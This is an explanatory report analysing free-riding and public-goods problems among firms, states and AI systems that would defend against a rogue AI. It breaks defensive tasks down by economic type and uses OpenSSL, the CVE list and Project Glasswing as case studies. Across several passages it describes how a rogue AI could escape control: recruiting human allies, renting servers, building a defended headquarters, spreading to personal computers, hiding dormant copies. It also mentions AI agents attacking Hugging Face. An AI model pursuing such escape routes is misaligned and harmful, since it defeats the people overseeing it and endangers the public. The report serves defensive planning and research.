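# Collective action and free-riding among defenders against a rogue AI

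## The argument that many AIs keep each other in check, and what it assumes about defenders

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and against their wishes. Most work on this danger is about prevention, such as how to train systems that do not go rogue and how to test them before release. Newer work looks at what people would do if prevention failed. That depends on defenders, meaning any firms, states or other bodies, along with the AI systems working for them, that could help prevent, detect or stop a rogue AI. Defenders include AI developers, cloud providers, banks, power companies, police forces and armies. They all benefit when someone stops a rogue AI, even if they did nothing to help, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. This became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company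 that hosts AI models.

### The optimistic argument

People who doubt that an AI could take over the world often point out that it would be badly outnumbered. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this point to TIME magazine in early 2024. The interviewer, Perrigo, reports in *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist* that LeCun expected any badly behaved AI to meet "smarter, good AIs taking them down", much as police and armies deal with violent people. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a forum post that argues against AI doom, said that a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of other agents, human and artificial, to gain control of the world. The commenter thought this extremely unlikely in a world of specialists.

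Written out, the argument goes like this:

1. The world contains many AI systems.
2. Most of them serve people.
3. Together, people and the AI systems that serve them are stronger than any rogue AI.
4. Therefore they stop the rogue AI.

The conclusion does not follow, because defenders may be strong enough to stop a rogue AI and still not act. The argument also needs the premise that they will use their strength against the rogue, early enough and with enough coordination to succeed.

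The optimistic argument assumes that there will be defenders but leaves out who they will be. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes offers an analogy in *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a 2023 public debate in which LeCun took part. Fires seldom spread through whole cities because fire departments and fire codes prevent it. An outside observer can fairly conclude that spreading fires are a small problem, but the fire chief can't reason that way, because the problem stays small only as long as the chief keeps working on it.

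There is still a decent case for the missing premise, because nearly everyone would lose from an AI takeover. Ordinary wars have neutrals and profiteers, but it is hard to name a government, a company or even a criminal gang that would do well under a rogue AI with goals of its own. So nearly everyone has a self-interested reason to resist. Holden Karnofsky, who argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity, concedes part of this. He accepts that if the AIs' intentions became obvious to everyone, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are.

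### Doubts about the argument

Karnofsky responds to the "balance of power" objection by arguing that it does not help for many companies and governments to have AI if AI systems collectively want something people do not and are willing to coordinate. The outcome then depends on how the total number and resources of AIs compare with those of humans. Karnofsky estimates that whoever trains the first AI able to do roughly any job a person can do remotely could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the headcount of the US armed forces. Byrnes makes a related criticism of LeCun, that good people cannot use powerful good AIs against bad ones if nobody has worked out how to build a powerful AI that is good.

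Both replies may be right, but they imply that there would be no defenders, so they don't help predict what defenders would do. From here on, this report assumes that most AI capacity does serve people.

Some of Karnofsky's other points still hold despite that concession. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people still go from not fighting to fighting quickly once they see a chance to win together. Karnofsky also describes a scenario, which he labels speculative, in which AI systems recruit human allies to buy property and rent servers, and build up what amounts to a headquarters. The headquarters acquires enough destructive power that people hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. Everyone can see that the AIs there are seeking autonomy and doing some unethical things, but the full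 scale of the threat stays unclear. The scenario involves a large population of AIs acting together, but one rogue system able to hurt whoever moves against it would be enough to cause the same hesitation.

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues more pessimistically that powerful good AGIs (artificial general intelligences, AIs that match people across most intellectual work) would in many scenarios fail to stop bad ones. This is because attack is easier than defense, people would not trust even good AGIs enough to let them act freely, and defenders would have limited resources. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The remaining remedies are drastic, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or handing defense to friendly AGIs that do not accept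 human correction, and Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to adopt them. The claim about attack and defense concerns ability, and how far it holds varies a good deal by domain. The claim about trust does more damage to the argument that many AIs keep each other in check because, if it is right, responsible people would hold back their own systems even where defenders are stronger.

The law would also restrict defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, an essay on whether defensive AI could counter hostile AI, points out that an AI that obeys its owners has to obey the law, since its owners are liable for what it does. A private security company may have few legal options outside its clients' own servers. Police can act only on their own territory and only after someone breaks a law, and an army that acts abroad risks a war. The owners of a suspected AI may also refuse to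 let defenders intervene because they do not believe it is dangerous. A rogue AI has none of these limits. The essay also lists some advantages that lawful defenders have: money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. It is unclear whether these outweigh a rogue AI's freedom to break into any server in the world.

Defenders can't solve the problem simply by building more defensive AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offense, sometimes unpredictably. The organizations with the most force have not planned for a rogue AI either. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on US defense, finds that existing doctrine concentrates on states and groups of people and overlooks this kind of opponent.

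### What defenders would have to do

"Stopping a rogue AI" sounds like one act. It is closer to a dozen jobs in different hands. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides the response into detection, verification, containment, neutralization and recovery, with resilience as something to build beforehand. Put in terms of who has to do what, the list looks roughly like this:

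- Harden systems in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that demands cryptographic authorization before an autonomous machine can act, and physical shutoffs for energy infrastructure that only humans can operate.
- Detect the rogue, and check that the alarm is real.
- Warn everyone else who might be a target or might be hosting it.
- Deny it computing power and money. Cloud companies would have to turn away a paying customer, and banks would have to freeze an account that may belong, on paper, to a human ally.
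- Shut it down. This means finding the physical machines it runs on, and then making sure that no dormant copies remain, because otherwise the incident starts again when defenders relax.
- Recover, which includes repairing the damage that the defenders did themselves.

The shutdown gets harder if the system has time to spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls it relatively straightforward while the system is confined to datacenters. Once the system has spread to personal computers, the paper describes the feasibility of a shutdown as uncertain, and the options it lists for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over a wide area. A week's delay at the detection stage could therefore make a shutdown far more destructive, and the damage may fall on parties other than the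 one that delayed.

Every item on the list has that mismatch. A cloud company that shuts down a datacenter loses revenue and its customers lose service, but the shutdown protects the whole world. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that everyone benefits from the capacity to respond when safety measures fail, but the costs fall on whoever must slow development, restrict a product or keep staff and equipment on standby. No single actor has authority over all the domains involved. The leading labs have written triggers for tightening their own safeguards, but Mengesha finds that these govern each lab's internal decisions and do little to coordinate a response with anyone else.

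### Why a shared interest is not enough

Economists call a benefit of this sort a public good, meaning that nobody can be kept from enjoying it and one person's use does not diminish it for others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* credits the part of the definition about use to Paul Samuelson in 1954, and the part about exclusion to Richard Musgrave, who added it in 1959. Its standard example is national defense. An army that keeps out an invader protects residents whether or not they paid for it, and protecting one more resident takes nothing from the rest. Stopping a rogue AI fits the definition well, though some parts of the job are private goods and the public ones are not all of the same kind.

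Free-riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A group has a collective action problem when each member does best by not contributing, even though all would be better off if everyone contributed.

In the classic treatment, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group "will not act to achieve their common or group interests", even when they agree completely on what those interests are and how to pursue them. Social scientists had generally assumed that people who share an interest will act on it as a group. Olson compared large groups to a competitive market. Every wheat farmer would like a higher price, which requires farmers to grow less wheat, but each farmer does best if only the others cut back. Each has the same reason not to pay for a lobby that asks the government for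 price supports.

Olson argues that in a large group nobody notices one missing payer, so nobody reacts. A sensible farmer therefore has no reason to fear that others will stop paying if he does. Olson uses the state to show that loyalty isn't enough to make people pay either. A state can call on patriotism, ideology and a common culture, and it provides the order on which all business depends, yet every major state in modern history has had to tax because it could not live on voluntary contributions.

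Olson lists defense and police protection among the public goods that require taxation, and LeCun uses the same two as his examples of how good AIs would deal with bad ones. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the optimistic argument. Police officers go after criminals because a government collects taxes, pays their salaries and gives them orders. So far, little obliges a company to use its AI systems against someone else's rogue AI.

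Olson allowed for exceptions. People may contribute if they are coerced or if there is a separate reward that only contributors receive. Small groups may also contribute voluntarily, though usually less than would be best for them. Some defensive tasks fall to a handful of AI developers and cloud companies, and for those tasks the theory predicts too little effort rather than none. Later research also suggests that people are more willing to contribute than Olson thought. The political scientist Ostrom writes in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that his claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments have challenged the standard analysis to some extent.

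Suppose that a shared program for detecting rogue AIs costs 10 and is worth 3 to each of 20 defenders. The total benefit is 60, a net gain of 50, so the group should buy it. But a defender who buys it alone pays 10 for a benefit of 3. The table shows what happens when several defenders split the cost equally and the program protects everyone.

| Defenders who pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Net gain to each non-payer |
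| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.00 | −7.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.33 | −0.33 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | none left |

In every row, non-payers do better than payers. If all 20 defenders pay, any one of them can drop out and gain 0.50, and the other 19 will still find the program worth buying. Payers keep having an incentive to drop out until only four remain. If one of those four left, the program would end, because the remaining three would each lose money by paying for it. So four defenders could in principle keep funding the program for all 20. But each defender would rather be one of the 16 who don't pay, and the example doesn't determine which four do.

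Companies already face a similar problem. Each one sees only the traces an attacker leaves on its own network, so it needs data from other organizations to spot a pattern across many networks. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), an economic model of cybersecurity, treats this pooling of signals as a public good that the market undersupplies. It also concludes that each organization overspends on its private defenses, partly because a well-defended target sends the attacker to somebody else. The overspending follows from the model, but the paper acknowledges that its claim about undersupply rests on an analogy. That claim is the ordinary public-goods argument, and there is no obvious reason for it to fail here.

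The program can be worth only 3 to a defender, even though a takeover would be a catastrophe, because its value is the defender's loss from a takeover multiplied by the reduction in the probability of one. If each defender would lose 300 in a takeover, and the program makes a takeover one percentage point less likely, it is worth 3 to each of them. The program costs 10, so no defender buys it alone, although each stands to lose thirty times that amount.

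If each defender stood to lose more than 1,000, the problem would go away, because any one of them would be willing to pay the full cost alone. This is the strongest argument for the missing premise, and it might hold for some defenders and some cheap measures. It is weaker for companies, because a company can lose no more than everything it has, so its financial loss from human extinction would be no greater than from an ordinary bankruptcy. A large state, with a whole population to protect, might well have enough at stake to pay for the defense by itself.

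## Which parts of defense are public goods, and of what kind

How much damage free-riding does, and whether a rich volunteer can make up for it, depends on how the efforts of different defenders combine. A large state could pay for a detection program by itself, and everyone else would be protected too. But it could not enforce a worldwide ban on renting servers to a rogue AI by itself, because one careless cloud company in another country would break the ban, however much the state spent at home.

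### How efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules of practical importance, in which the amount equals either the smallest contribution or the largest. Other economists have studied goods that appear only once contributions reach a certain total. In the table, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ are the contributions of n defenders, and X is the amount of defense that all of them get.

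| Kind of good | Formula | Picture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total-effort | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength depends on the combined work of all the builders |
| Weakest-link | X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | A wall that an attacker climbs at its lowest point |
| Best-shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest counts |
| Threshold | X = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | A gate that keeps nobody out until it is finished |

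The wall analogies come from *System Reliability and Free Riding*, a paper about computer systems by the economist Hal Varian. The detection program in the earlier example was a threshold good because it cost 10 and a budget of 9 would have bought nothing.

Weakest-link goods tend to arise where any member of a group can prevent success by failing, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. Best-shot goods tend to arise where the group needs only one success and any member's attempt might achieve it.

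Many real cases fall between the ordinary sum and the weakest-link rule. In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) gives the formula X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ for some of them, with the contributions ranked from smallest to largest. The formula gives the ordinary sum if every weight is 1, and the weakest-link rule if w₁ is 1 and the other weights are 0. Suppose three defenders contribute 2, 4 and 8, and the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for a total of 6. One more unit from the smallest contributor adds 1, while one from the largest adds only 0.25. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) calls such goods "weaker-link", and several defensive tasks look more like this than like a pure minimum.

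### Who contributes under each rule

Varian's model has two parties, each of which chooses how much effort to put into a shared system. The system works with probability P(F(x₁, x₂)), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of their efforts. Party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort, so its expected payoff is

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

More effort makes the system more reliable, with diminishing returns. Varian then looks for the Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices in which neither party would gain by changing only its own choice.

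When efforts add up, each party wants the total to rise until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs that party, which for party 1 means v₁P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁. This condition determines the total each party wants, but not who supplies it. Suppose party A wants a total of 10 and party B wants 6. If A supplies 10, B already has more than it wants and adds nothing. If B supplies 6, A adds 4, and B then has a reason to cut back. The only stable outcome is for A to supply all 10. In general, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort, and the others free-ride on it. Varian gets the same result for best-shot goods.

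That party does too little because it ignores what the system is worth to others. It may also be the wrong party to do the work. The group as a whole does best when the work goes to whoever can provide reliability most cheaply, which may not be the party that cares most about it.

Suppose 100 identical defenders each gain 100 if the system works and lose 1 per unit of effort they contribute, and the probability that it works is P(X) = X/(1 + X), where X is their total effort. If each defender counts only its own gain, they stop adding effort when 100/(1 + X)² = 1, at X = 9, and the system works 90% of the time. The total effort that is best for the group satisfies 10,000/(1 + X)² = 1, which gives X = 99, and the system would then work 99% of the time. Free-riding makes failure ten times as likely in this example. Adding defenders widens the gap, because the best total effort rises with each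 new member while the actual total stays at 9.

Under the weakest-link rule, the same 100 defenders have no free-riding problem. If the others each put in 9 units of effort, a defender that puts in less lowers its own protection as well as everyone else's, so it also puts in 9. The group could not do better, because raising the minimum by one unit takes 100 units of effort instead of one. The defenders reach 90% reliability with a hundred times the effort the total-effort good needed.

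Reliability can fall when the defenders differ. If one of them is replaced by a company that gains only 4 if the system works, that company stops adding effort when 4/(1 + x)² = 1, at x = 1, and reliability falls to 50% for everyone. The other 99 have no reason to do more than 1 unit each, since effort above the minimum is wasted. Varian concludes that when parties' costs vary, adding more of them makes total-effort systems more reliable, because a bigger group is more likely to include somebody with very low costs, but makes weakest-link systems less reliable, because it is also more likely to include somebody with very high costs. *Public goods, group size, and provision aggregation* (Liu and Sandler, 2024), a later and more general analysis, also finds that the effect of group size depends on the rule for combining efforts.

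The two kinds of good need different legal remedies. Where efforts add up, Varian finds that a court can get the right result by charging the party with the lowest cost of effort for the losses that a failure imposes on others. If the money fully compensates the victims, they stop making any effort. That does no harm where only one party should be working anyway, but a weakest-link system fails unless everyone works. The remedy there is a standard of care, with liability only for those who fall below it.

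All this treats the threat as fixed. Varian also considers an attacker whose effort cancels the defender's, unit for unit. The outcome depends on each side's cost of effort divided by what it has at stake. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter it. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue. Varian doesn't connect this result to free-riding, but the two seem related. A group of defenders acting as one would count all its members' losses, so its ratio might be low enough to deter an attacker. A single member that counts only its own losses has a higher ratio, and the same attacker may never stop attacking it. A rogue AI that can copy itself cheaply would have a low cost of effort.

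### Temptation and doubt

Hirshleifer's theory predicts the least free-riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested this in the laboratory with participants who moved one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it (*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, 1989).

The outcome of weakest-link tasks depends a great deal on the order of moves. In Varian's model of the weakest-link case, a party that moves first knows that the other will match its effort up to a point, so the two settle on the best of the equilibria. When everyone moves at the same time, there are many equilibria, including one in which nobody does anything, even though each party would do its share if it knew that the others would do theirs.

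Experiments in which people choose simultaneously show how badly that can go. Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, collects results from a game in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and the payoff depends on the lowest number anyone picks. In Weber's version, everyone earns $0.90 if everyone picks 7. A player who picks 7 while somebody else picks 1 loses $0.30. Picking 1 earns $0.30 whatever the others do. Here is what earlier studies found in the fifth round:

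| Players in the group | Groups | Groups in which everyone picked 7 | Groups in which someone picked 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Nobody in these games can gain by free-riding. Large groups fail because each player doubts the others, and a group of 15 nearly always includes someone the rest have reason to doubt. The players mostly could not talk to one another, so coordinating was harder for them than it would be for cloud companies, but Weber notes that large groups struggle even when they can communicate.

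Weber found a way to avoid this. Five control groups that started with 12 players all ended up with a minimum of 1. Other groups started with two players and added the rest a few at a time, and several of these kept a higher minimum at full size, in some cases the highest possible. This worked only if newcomers could see the group's earlier play. For defenders, this suggests starting a common standard among a handful of large providers and letting others join once there is a record they can see.

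Whether a threshold good is provided also depends on what people expect of each other. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, show that it is an equilibrium for exactly the required number of people to contribute, because each contributor knows that the good would disappear if they dropped out. If the good needs several contributors, it is also an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because a single contribution would achieve nothing. People have a harder task when they don't know the threshold, especially, according to *All It Takes Is One* (2021), when the weakest-link rule also applies.

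### The same rules between countries

Governments can force their citizens to pay taxes, but no one can force governments to, so the economist Scott Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods by the kind of cooperation they need. Barrett's "single best effort" corresponds to best-shot, "aggregate effort" to total-effort, and "weakest link" to the category of the same name. The book also has categories for mutual restraint, where all countries must refrain from something, and coordination, where they must all do the same thing, such as measure time the same way.

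The research group AI Impacts (2016) reproduces Barrett's classification of public goods and applies it to developing safe superintelligence. In this classification, defending the Earth against an asteroid is a single-best-effort good, because one country or coalition can do it and has enough reason to. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, and slowing climate change takes aggregate effort. Barrett expects that enforcing an agreement will usually be hard for disease eradication and climate change, and easy for asteroid defense, where there is little to enforce.

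In a review of Barrett's book, Anomaly (2009) points out that best-shot goods also tend to be undersupplied without coordination, because leaders prefer to leave the cost to another country that could afford it. A good's category does not by itself determine how well it is supplied. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change both take aggregate effort, but countries have done far better at protecting the ozone layer. Barrett credits the ozone treaty, which imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out. Anomaly adds that the chemicals that destroyed ozone had cheap substitutes, while cleaner energy was expensive.

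Weakest-link goods can be provided if stronger members pay to bring weaker ones up to standard. Eradicating smallpox required every country where the disease survived to eliminate it. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which takes its figures from Barrett, reports that international donors provided $98 million and endemic countries provided $200 million. The United States was the largest donor, and it saves the equivalent of its contribution every 26 days because it no longer has to vaccinate people or treat the disease. Paying to help other countries eliminate smallpox was therefore a good investment for the United States, even with no guarantee that other rich countries would contribute.

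Hirshleifer thinks underprovision is worst for best-shot goods, whereas Sandler (2020), in *COVID-19 and Collective Action*, thinks best-shot activities, such as developing a vaccine, are more likely to turn out well than weakest-link ones. Both can be right, because Hirshleifer compares what a group provides with what would be best for it, while Sandler asks whether the activity succeeds. Every member is strongly tempted to free-ride on a best-shot good, but it needs only one able and willing provider, and the world has a few of those. A weakest-link good offers little temptation to free-ride, but it needs everyone, including countries that can't afford their part. Sandler's question is more useful here, because a defense that stops the rogue AI has succeeded even if an ideal group would have spent twice as much on it.

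### Sorting the defensive tasks

Researchers have already applied these categories to AI, mostly to prevention. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues count breakthroughs in verifying or hardening AI systems as best-shot goods. They treat basic monitoring as a weakest-link good, needed wherever anyone develops or uses AI. AI Impacts likewise puts technical AI safety work under single best effort. Classifying the work of stopping an existing rogue AI takes a few more judgment calls.

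| Task | Kind of good | Whose effort matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening one's own systems | Mostly private | The owner |
| Inventing a general method of detection | Best-shot | The most capable lab or agency |
| Watching networks for signs of a rogue | Total-effort | Everyone who can see part of its activity |
| Checking that an alarm is real | Best-shot | Whoever has the best access and expertise |
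| Sending the first warning | Best-shot | Whoever knows first |
| Keeping a response team on standby | Threshold | Enough funders to pay for a full team |
| Denying computing power | Weakest-link | The laxest provider |
| Denying money | Between weakest-link and total-effort | Lax banks and payment companies |
| Shutting down a rogue inside one datacenter | Best-shot | The datacenter's operator |
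| Shutting down a rogue that has spread | Weakest-link | The owners of the last machines it runs on |
| Recovering | Mostly private, with shared parts | Each victim, and the operators of shared infrastructure |

Denying computing power is the clearest case of a weakest-link task. Suppose that 100 companies each rent out enough computing power to keep a rogue AI running, and each has a 99% chance of refusing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 refuse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require each company to refuse 99.95% of the time. With only ten companies, each still at 99%, the chance that all refuse is about 90%, so the number of providers matters about as much as how careful each one is.

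Strictly speaking, the chance that every company refuses is a product of probabilities, not a minimum, but the incentives are similar because one company that never refuses brings the product to zero. Care is also worth more when others are careful. If the other 99 companies each refuse 99% of the time, a company that goes from 99% to refusing every time raises the chance of a complete refusal by less than 0.4 percentage points. If the others always refuse, the same improvement adds a full point. A company that expects others to be careless therefore has less reason to spend money on checks, much like the players who picked 1 because they expected someone else to pick it.

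The assumption that companies fail independently probably isn't right. If all 100 companies relied on the same service to identify rogue customers, and it worked 99% of the time, they would all refuse 99% of the time and all fail together the other 1%. Shared identification turns much of a weakest-link task into a best-shot one, which is a large gain if somebody can build a good service and every company uses it. But a rogue AI could apply many times under different names, and a company that catches 99% of those applications will eventually let one through.

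A rogue AI with a single provider is much less dangerous than one with a hundred, so limiting its growth is closer to a total-effort task, in which each refusal takes away some capacity. Ending the incident is better described as weakest-link, because a rogue AI that keeps even one provider can wait, earn money and try again. Barrett's category of mutual restraint also fits to some extent, since providers only have to refrain from a sale. But restraint in Barrett's sense needs no financing, and a provider has to pay someone to identify the rogue AI among its customers before it can refuse the sale.

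A rogue AI's money is more divisible than a foothold. Each frozen account leaves it with less, so banks that act against it help even when others don't. But a single bank that doesn't vet its customers could hold all of the AI's money, and it would attract the accounts that other banks turned away. The weighted formula suits this case, with most of the weight on the laxest institutions.

A general method of detection is at the other extreme. If 100 labs each have a 1% chance of inventing a good one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. The calculation is the same as for the 100 cloud companies, except that here one success is enough. Everyone can then use the method, but using it is a separate task. A method that finds rogue AIs in server logs doesn't help a company that keeps no logs, and nobody detects a rogue on a network that nobody watches. The table therefore lists watching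 as total-effort. A single defender may happen to see the decisive clue, which would make watching best-shot, but more often the clues are scattered across many networks.

Shutting down a rogue AI becomes a different kind of public good as the system spreads. One datacenter operator could do it alone at the start, but after a delay it needs everybody, and Weber's results with large groups suggest that such an effort is likely to go badly.

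Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers, since each party may leave the work to others. This worry is reasonable for the task of watching networks, but weaker for the best-shot tasks, where the classification points to particular organizations. Few labs could plausibly invent a general method of detection, and only one operator controls a given datacenter.

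### Private locks and moving the attacker along

The largest part of defense by cost is probably a private good, and Olson's theory predicts no shortage of that part. A bank that secures its servers protects its own money, so it has ample reason to do so whatever other banks do. Countries get similar private benefits from spending on an alliance.

Other parts of defense are what economists call club goods, which benefit many people at once but which the provider can withhold from outsiders. A group of companies can share warnings only among members, and a security firm can sell its list of known attackers to subscribers. Membership fees pay for the service, so free-riding is less of a problem, but the organizations that don't join may include the weak links. Whether a detection method becomes a public good depends partly on whether its owner shares it. Blomquist and colleagues note that countries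 may prefer to keep safety tools to themselves to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

Private defense can also make things worse for others, which leads to the overspending that *The Adversarial Discount* predicts. In a simple example, an attacker will break into one of two companies and cause a loss of 10. If they are equally protected, each expects to lose 5. A lock costs 3 and doesn't stop the attacker, but if only one company has a lock, the attacker goes to the other. Both companies therefore buy locks, and each still expects to lose 5 on top of the 3 it spent.

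| | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither buys a lock | 5 | 5 |
| Only A buys a lock | 3 | 10 |
| Only B buys a lock | 10 | 3 |
| Both buy locks | 8 | 8 |

Whatever B does, A is better off with a lock, and the same goes for B. So both buy one, the attack happens anyway, and each ends up with an expected cost of 8 instead of 5. This is a collective action problem of overspending. The two would do better to agree to buy fewer locks or, better still, to spend the same money on catching the attacker.

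The example is extreme, since most real locks also stop some attacks. It also assumes that the attacker can hit only one target. That is reasonable for a small criminal gang or a rogue AI looking for one server to hide on, but less so for a rogue AI that can run thousands of copies of itself and try every company at once. Locks then push less harm onto neighbors, and may even protect them, because the rogue AI can't use a company's computers to attack others if it can't break into them.

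Pushing a rogue AI toward a weaker target is also shortsighted, because a rogue that settles in a badly run datacenter may come back stronger, unlike a burglar who robs the neighbor and is gone the next day. A far-sighted company would take that into account, but most of the future damage would fall on others, so the company would still have the usual incentive to do too little.

These considerations predict plenty of private protection, some of it wasteful, and a reasonable supply of services for paying members. The shortages should be in things that nobody can charge for.

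### Shared software as a test

Shared software offers a way to check the last of these predictions. Many companies depend on the same free programs, and a flaw in one exposes everyone who uses it. A repair is close to a pure public good, since anyone can download the new version.

OpenSSL, which encrypts traffic between websites and their users, is the standard example. The public learned how little funding it had after researchers announced a serious flaw in it, called Heartbleed, in April 2014. KALW (2014) reported that Fortune 1000 companies relied on OpenSSL for their core business, but that the foundation behind it had received only $2,000 for upkeep in 2013 and one person worked on the software full time. ACM Queue, a magazine for programmers, estimated that $2,000 buys about 20 hours a year from a good programmer, for a program of more than half a million lines.

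The same foundation earned far more from support and consulting than from donations. Its president, Steve Marquess, wrote in a post quoted in *economics of free software* (2014) that it sold support contracts and did work for hire, though its gross revenue had never exceeded $1 million in a year. According to KALW, the contract money paid for work specific to each company. So businesses paid the people who wrote OpenSSL for work that benefited them individually, but not for the work that benefited everyone. This pattern is hard to explain by a lack of money or by not knowing that OpenSSL existed, and it strongly supports Olson's theory.

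The program existed, and kept a large part of the internet running, because a few people were willing to work on it for little reward, which Olson's theory doesn't predict. Marquess's account, as reported by Zeus News, attributes their willingness to pride in craftsmanship and a sense of responsibility. A defense against rogue AI might also benefit a lot from such people, though one full-time volunteer is too few to depend on.

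Small donors responded to Heartbleed first. About 200 donations arrived in the week or so after the announcement, and ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* put the total at $9,000, mostly from individuals. Marquess wanted enough for half a dozen full-time staff. Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, IBM, Cisco and Amazon were then among the large companies that agreed to give $300,000 each over three years, according to a summary on LXer. Those seven pledges alone come to $700,000 a year, 350 times the yearly donations before Heartbleed.

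Heartbleed made a disaster seem more likely and drew more people's attention, but it did not change the incentive to free-ride. Google could have left the bill to Microsoft in May 2014 as easily as in March. Inattention must therefore explain part of the earlier neglect, and $100,000 a year was trivial for any of these companies compared with what a flaw could cost them. This weakens the hope that a defender with enough at stake will simply pay, since several companies had enough at stake before Heartbleed and paid only afterwards. ACM Queue put it bitterly: "IT security is a game you can win only by losing first." That is an acceptable way to learn about encryption software, but it may not be an option with a rogue AI.

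The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list shows what can go wrong when one funder pays for something everyone uses. It gives each publicly known software flaw a number, so that a company in Japan and a government office in Brazil can be sure they mean the same one. In Barrett's scheme the list is a coordination good, which should need neither enforcement nor financing, but someone has to run it. MITRE, an American nonprofit, does so under a contract with the US government. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that its funding would run out the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract at the last moment, for eleven months, and some members of the list's board announced a foundation to broaden its support.

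Other governments and the whole security industry had used the list for a quarter of a century and left most of the bill to the US government. Varian's model predicts this outcome for a best-shot or total-effort good, where one party carries the cost and the rest free-ride. The arrangement worked well while the US government paid, but it left everyone exposed to a budget decision in a single agency. Some board members were worried about depending on one government and had spent the previous year planning to move the list to a nonprofit foundation, but they announced the foundation only after MITRE's warning.

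Project Glasswing, by contrast, was funded before a disaster. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that it would give selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, without releasing it to the public. It acted because it expected other developers to have similar models before long. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

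Glasswing is a more encouraging example of voluntary provision than OpenSSL. Anthropic had a capability that others lacked and used it for defense at its own expense, which is how a best-shot good is supposed to be provided. But this is limited evidence that firms will provide such goods voluntarily, because credits for a company's own product cost it less than their face value and introduce large customers to the product. Anthropic also had a reputation to protect, since it had built the model that made the problem urgent. The $4 million in donations is the part of the promised money that most resembles a gift to the public.

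The benefits also include more than one kind of good. Access to the model was a club good, and Anthropic chose the members. A repaired flaw in a free program is a public good that reaches every user who installs the update, including those who have never heard of Glasswing. Even the best bug-finder can't install the update on other people's servers, so the laxest administrator matters again.

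## Who pays when defenders are unequal: burden-sharing in alliances

Anthropic paid for Project Glasswing and the US government paid for the CVE list, while most of those who benefited paid nothing. Military alliances have a similar pattern. NATO members have argued for decades about burden-sharing, or how to divide the costs of their common defense. They publish what they spend, so economists have been able to test theories of who pays against sixty years of figures.

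### Why the largest ally pays

In the 1960s the United States spent a larger share of its income on defense than its European allies did, although the allies were closer to the Soviet Union and less able to defend themselves alone. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) showed that national interest was enough to explain the difference, which some people had put down to American moral superiority.

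Each ally in their model decides how much defense to buy after counting what the others provide. In a simple version, each ally's payoff is

v · ln(G) − g

where G is the alliance's total defense, g is the ally's own contribution, and v is how much the ally has at stake. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. One more unit is worth v/G to the ally and costs it 1, so the ally stops buying when G reaches v.

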